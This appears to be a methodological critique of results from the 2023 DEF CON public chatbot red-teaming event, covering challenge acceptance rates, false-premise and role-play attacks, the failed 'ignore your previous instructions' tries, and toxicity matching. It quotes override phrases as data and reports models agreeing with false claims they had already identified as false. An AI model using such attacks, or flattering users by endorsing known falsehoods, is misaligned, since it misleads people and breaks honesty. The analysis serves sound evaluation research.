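| Challenge | Conversations | Share of submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty arithmetic | 1,668 | 76% |
| Made-up places | 1,069 | 61% |
| False legal information | 435 | 45% |
| Overcorrection for a minority group | 191 | 40% |
| Calling a group less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excusing human rights abuses | 529 | 20% |

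The arithmetic result is good evidence that a failure recurs. If participants submitted 37% of these conversations, the same share as at the event overall, judges accepted about 460 examples, which is too many for one person to have found by luck.

Participants could choose hard calculations, keep asking until the model made a mistake, and submit only then, so the 76% doesn't measure how often the models got calculations wrong. To estimate an error rate for ordinary use, researchers would need to draw calculations from real requests and send each one several times to each named model.

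The gap between 76% and 20% also doesn't show that the models were worse at arithmetic than at refusing to excuse abuses. A participant could check a sum with a calculator before submitting it, but had to guess which remarks about child marriage a judge would consider "apologetic". Suppose people submitted 10% of their arithmetic conversations and 50% of those about human rights. The success rates per conversation would then be 7.6% and 10%, which reverses the order.

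Judging errors matter more for the lower figure. If judges accepted every real success and a tenth of the unsuccessful submissions, the true rates would be 73% for arithmetic and 11% for human rights. A proper test would use a fixed set of requests about the abuses in the challenge and have several people grade every reply against a written rule.

The overcorrection result is a claim about unequal treatment of groups, and the evidence for it is much weaker. At the average submission rate, the 191 conversations would have produced only about 28 accepted examples, each based on a single comparison. All 28 could have come from one model, possibly Google's, since Google was one of the eight developers. The 40% is therefore weak support for ITPro Today's suggestion that Google's Gemini was not the only model with overly blunt fixes for stereotypes. Supporting that claim would require sending many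 matched requests to each model separately.

### No successes in 580 tries

Both news accounts report that telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 tries. If the tries were independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.5% on the success rate. If they were also spread evenly over the eight models, each model had only about 73 tries, which raises the limit for any one model to about 4%.

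The attempts were probably not independent either. The organisers gave participants a handout describing known prompt injections, and one challenge was to replicate an injection, so nearly identical text may have come from many people. The result provides little evidence about paraphrases, or about instructions hidden in a document that the model reads.

The evidence better supports the weaker claim that this trick did worse than the average attack. If it had worked as often as the average conversation (15.5%), even 20 independent tries would all have failed only about 3% of the time. But participants may have saved the trick for difficult goals. Researchers could check this by sending each model the same harmful requests with and without the instruction, in several wordings.

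### False premises and role play

The organisers' most useful finding is that models often accepted a false claim built into a question. One participant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot replied that Qatar had large reserves of high-quality ore, although Qatar is not a major producer. This one transcript shows that the failure is possible, and similar examples suggest that it recurs.

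ITPro Today goes further and calls a false premise the surest way to make a chatbot fail. That claim compares tactics that participants used for different goals. A false premise suits a misinformation challenge, where a single wrong statement can be enough, but it is of little use for extracting a credit card number. False premises may look more effective partly because participants used them for easier goals.

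The role-play results show how hard these comparisons are to interpret. The transparency report's executive summary lists role play among the most successful strategies. But according to Axios, prompts beginning with "You are a", a common way to assign a role, succeeded in only 9.8% of 2,413 tries, compared with 15.5% of all conversations. Participants may have used role play on harder goals, or "tries" may mean single messages instead of conversations. A fair test would use the same false statement as the target for a neutral question, a question that assumes it is true, and a role-play request.

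The organisers thought models went along with false premises to be helpful and agreeable (Iyengar, 2024, *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety*). The Qatar transcript can't establish this, because the model may not have known which countries produce the most iron.

A later study distinguishes between models that don't know a claim is false and models that know but agree with the user anyway. The researchers describe their method in Stuff (2026). A model first generates true and false statements about a film or book, then tries to verify them in a separate conversation. The researchers then challenge the model with its own false statements, for example by mentioning how much they love a scene that doesn't exist. Models sometimes accepted claims they had already identified as false. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* adds that the models often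 mixed accurate history into the scenes they invented, which made the scenes more convincing.

This supports the organisers' explanation, although it doesn't show that false premises work better than other tactics. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, van Engelen and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for testing models against misinformation in high-risk fields. To find out how many ordinary users such failures affect, researchers would also need to know how often real questions contain false premises.

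### Hostile users and radicalisation

According to the executive summary, the models, unlike social media algorithms, did not further radicalise users who sent aggressive content. Most replies matched the harmfulness of the user's message, and a few calmed things down.

This combines a claim about text, which the event's transcripts can support, with a claim about people, which they can't, because radicalisation is a change in someone's beliefs and most of these users were only pretending to be hostile. Fifty minutes is also very short compared with years of social media use, and the event had no comparison group of social media users.

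Selection can bias even the claim about text. If researchers choose the messages that score highest for aggression, regression to the mean will make the replies look milder by comparison, so a model that escalates slightly could appear only to match the aggression in those messages.

Creo and colleagues found less matching in their combined data from six collections, most of it ordinary chatbot use. The model's side was toxic in 33% of the about 110,000 conversations in which the user's side was toxic. They used an automatic toxicity score with a cutoff, so their result doesn't contradict the DEF CON finding, but it shows that "matching" depends on the data and the measure. They also counted a conversation as normal if only the model was toxic, so their categories can't reveal escalation from a polite start.

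Researchers could test the claim about text by varying only the hostility of otherwise identical messages and following each conversation for several turns. Testing the claim about people would require a randomised study that measures users' views before and after weeks of use.

### What a large, varied crowd adds

Developers struggle to recruit so many different people. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop that red teaming at scale is something "you just can't do internally", even with a large evaluation team. Carlos Moreno, who leads an arts and culture nonprofit in Tulsa, asked a model about William H. Murray, an important figure in early Oklahoma history. The model praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his role in passing racist laws. A tester who didn't know the history could easily have accepted the answer, and an Oklahoma student might ask the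 same question for homework.

Scale also helps to separate systemic harms from unlikely ones, as the organisers argue. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, whatever people ask, should appear about twice in the event's 17,469. If 300 people independently found the same failure with different wordings, chance would be an implausible explanation. The DEF CON data suit this argument because so many people contributed a little each. Merging copied attacks and counting the people behind each failure would show which harms many people found independently.

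The organisers also argue that successful attacks resembled ordinary conversation. Axios quotes the report as saying "it is hard to distinguish an attack from acceptable use". People often tell chatbots about their opinions and circumstances, so a user could accidentally steer a model towards a false answer.

Creo and colleagues provide some support for the organisers' argument. They compared toxic conversations with normal ones on measures such as vocabulary and readability, and found negligible differences on nearly all of them. When they read a sample from the two DEF CON events and a site for sharing chats, most conversations were things like general knowledge questions rather than jailbreak attempts. Some of these may have been warm-ups. But in a challenge to elicit false geography, a general knowledge question is the attack, and a toxicity score would label the resulting falsehood as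 normal. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence about misinformation, where the organisers' argument is strongest.

A red-team conversation can also resemble ordinary use and still be rare among ordinary users. One participant got a chatbot to give Florida's GDP for the year 2500. The request needed no special skill, but few people would ever make it.

### Mixed systems, fixed challenges and easy targets

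The organisers acknowledge that they tested dissimilar systems without vendor labels, which makes any pooled rate hard to interpret. CyberScoop reports that at least one model had few or no safeguards, while NVIDIA's had extra protections. Suppose each model had the same number of conversations, and one failed in 60% of them while the other seven failed in 9%. The pooled rate would be about 15%, which does not match the rate of any model.

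The organisers reply that the mixture largely represents the range of AI systems available. That is a fair reason to include them all, but an average that reflects what the public encounters would have to weight each system by how much people use it. Because the labels are missing, researchers also cannot compare developers or rerun an attack on the model it first worked on. Cattell told CyberScoop that the agreements with developers were more constraining than he would have liked. Without those agreements, the event might not have happened.

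Friedler and colleagues go too far in objecting that fixing the challenges in advance prevented participants from finding "unknown unknowns". One challenge asked for attacks that were not on the handout, and open-ended topics such as political misinformation left room for surprises. But participants earned nothing for failures outside the 21 challenges, so the event can't show that other kinds of harm were rare.

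They also argue that red teaming works best when everyone can agree on what counts as a flaw, and poorly for contested ideas such as fairness. The disagreement about doctors supports this argument. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, and they ask who gets to define problematic behaviour. A report on a contested challenge should therefore include who judged it and the rule they used.

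*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) examines six red-teaming exercises, including DEF CON. It argues that crowds working under time limits concentrate on harms that are easy to produce, so more complex risks may go completely untested. The conversation counts partly support this. The challenge on made-up places, which the organisers rated for beginners, attracted 1,069 conversations. The one on inconsistencies between languages, rated for experts, was tested more thinly, with 414 conversations, or about 52 per model if participants spread them evenly.

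They argue more broadly that presenting red teaming as the answer to every safety concern verges on "security theater". Humane Intelligence, which led the analysis, doesn't present its event that way. Its researchers told Iyengar that public red teaming is no substitute for other measures, and they call their report a preliminary exploration. The criticism applies more to policymakers or companies who cite the event as proof of safety. AI Village raised its standard of evidence for the 2024 event.

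### Wording a finding

A justified report of the arithmetic result could read:

At a public event in August 2023, participants held 1,668 conversations in which they tried to make one of eight unlabelled chatbots get arithmetic wrong. Judges accepted 76% of the conversations that participants chose to submit. The failure therefore recurred under deliberate testing, but these figures do not measure the error rate of any one chatbot or of chatbots in ordinary use.

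An unjustified version would be:

> AI chatbots get maths wrong 76% of the time.

The short version drops the date, the denominator and the fact that people were trying to cause errors, and it extends the result to every chatbot. The other findings need to be stated with similar limits.

| Finding | Unjustified wording | Justified wording |
|---|---|---|
| No success in 580 tries | "Chatbots are now immune to prompt injection." | "Telling the chatbots to ignore their previous instructions failed in all 580 recorded tries. Other forms of prompt injection may work." |
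| False premises | "False premises are the best way to make any chatbot fail." | "Some chatbots repeated and elaborated on false claims in users' questions. The event did not compare this tactic with others on the same goals." |
| Hostile messages | "Chatbots don't radicalise people." | "Replies were usually about as harmful as the messages they answered. The event did not measure changes in users' beliefs." |
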